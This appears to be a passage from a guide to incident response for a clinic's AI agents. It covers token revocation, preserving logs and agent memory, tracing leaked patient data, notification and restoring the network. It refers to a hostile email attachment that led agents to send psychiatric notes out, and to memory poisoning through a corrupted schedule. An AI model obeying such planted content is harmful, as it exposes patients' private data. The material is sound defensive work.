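When staff revoke a token, they can easily miss the credentials derived from it. When the front-desk agent exchanges its token for one that works at the records agent, the clinic's authorisation server should record the link, so that staff can revoke both together. Some systems let an agent create a narrower token without contacting the server, so the server has no record of the link. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* reports that the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, considers revocation in these systems "largely unsolved".

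One partial solution is a credential that lapses unless the agent above its holder keeps proving that it is still active. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a published design of this kind, in which stopping the first agent eventually cuts off every agent below it. Those agents keep their access for only a limited time, provided that the clocks and keys are reliable.

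An intruder may also have created new credentials, so Google Cloud advises searching the logs for keys and user accounts created during the incident. Leon cites earlier research in which a deleted Amazon key kept working for four seconds, long enough to create new ones.

Revoking too much access can also cause harm. *VERA* (2026) requires that an agent stay active if it has another valid source of authority. For example, a hospital's records agent might serve both a compromised front-desk agent and emergency doctors. The hospital should withdraw the front-desk agent's delegation and leave the doctors' access in place, once it has checked that the records agent itself is sound.

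### Preserve the records and find what remains

Restarting an agent can erase the text it was working from, and deleting an account can make its history harder to read. Leon found that Google's usage graph grouped requests from all deleted keys under one "unknown" label. The clinic should disable an account rather than delete it where the service allows this. Staff should then copy the logs, the agents' contexts, the shared memory and the message queues to a place the agents cannot reach.

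They can then look for anything hostile that would survive a restart. In one of Zhan and colleagues' experiments, a home assistant read a corrupted schedule, and the contents entered its memory. Stopping harmful actions did not repair that memory. In 55 runs with a late alert, the assistant gave no correct answers afterwards, whichever method the researchers used to contain the fault.

If the clinic has recorded the source of each memory entry, staff can remove the entries that trace back to the hostile email. Otherwise, they may have to restore a copy of the memory from before the breach and re-enter later legitimate notes by hand. Staff should also compare the agents' instructions, tool descriptions and saved agent cards with the approved versions.

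To trace where the data went, staff follow the log forward from every chart the agents opened. They should first assume that any agent that received a diagnosis could have passed it on, then rule out recipients as the records allow. Revoking a token does not recall emails already sent, so if the messaging agent emailed psychiatric notes to the laboratory, the clinic has to ask the laboratory who read them, where it stored them and whether its agents sent them elsewhere.

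### Notify people and restore the network

The people who run affected systems need to know early, because revoking a credential can interrupt their work. When Amazon credentials leak, the UK Ministry of Justice instructs staff to delete the user, notify the team responsible, issue new credentials and check the logs for any use after the leak. Its instructions also cover cases where nobody knows which team is responsible. The clinic can avoid this problem by recording an owner for every agent.

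Patients, regulators and partner organisations may also have a right to be told, and the deadline for telling them may fall before the investigation ends. The clinic should look up its legal duties before a breach happens. A first notice can state which data the agents disclosed and what remains unknown, and the clinic can correct it later.

Before restoring the network, the clinic has to close the route the attacker used. If the attack began with a letter attached to Ana's email, new keys alone would not protect the agents from another such letter. The clinic could restrict the records agent to the question about blood tests and let the messaging agent write only to addresses already on a patient's record. It should then rerun all five tests, including the attack that succeeded and new variations on it.

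The old tokens also need time to expire before the clinic re-enables any accounts. Google Cloud advises waiting at least 60 minutes after disabling a service account, or longer if the organisation has extended its tokens' lifetime, because a stolen token could work again once the account is re-enabled. The clinic should also check that no dormant agent still has an old key. It can restore the scheduling agent first, since that agent cannot open charts, and the records agent last.

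The clinic can rehearse its response to a breach with test credentials. Staff revoke a credential while a harmless script keeps using it, and measure the time from revocation to the last accepted request. If that time is 16 minutes, they know to watch the account for longer than that in a real incident.
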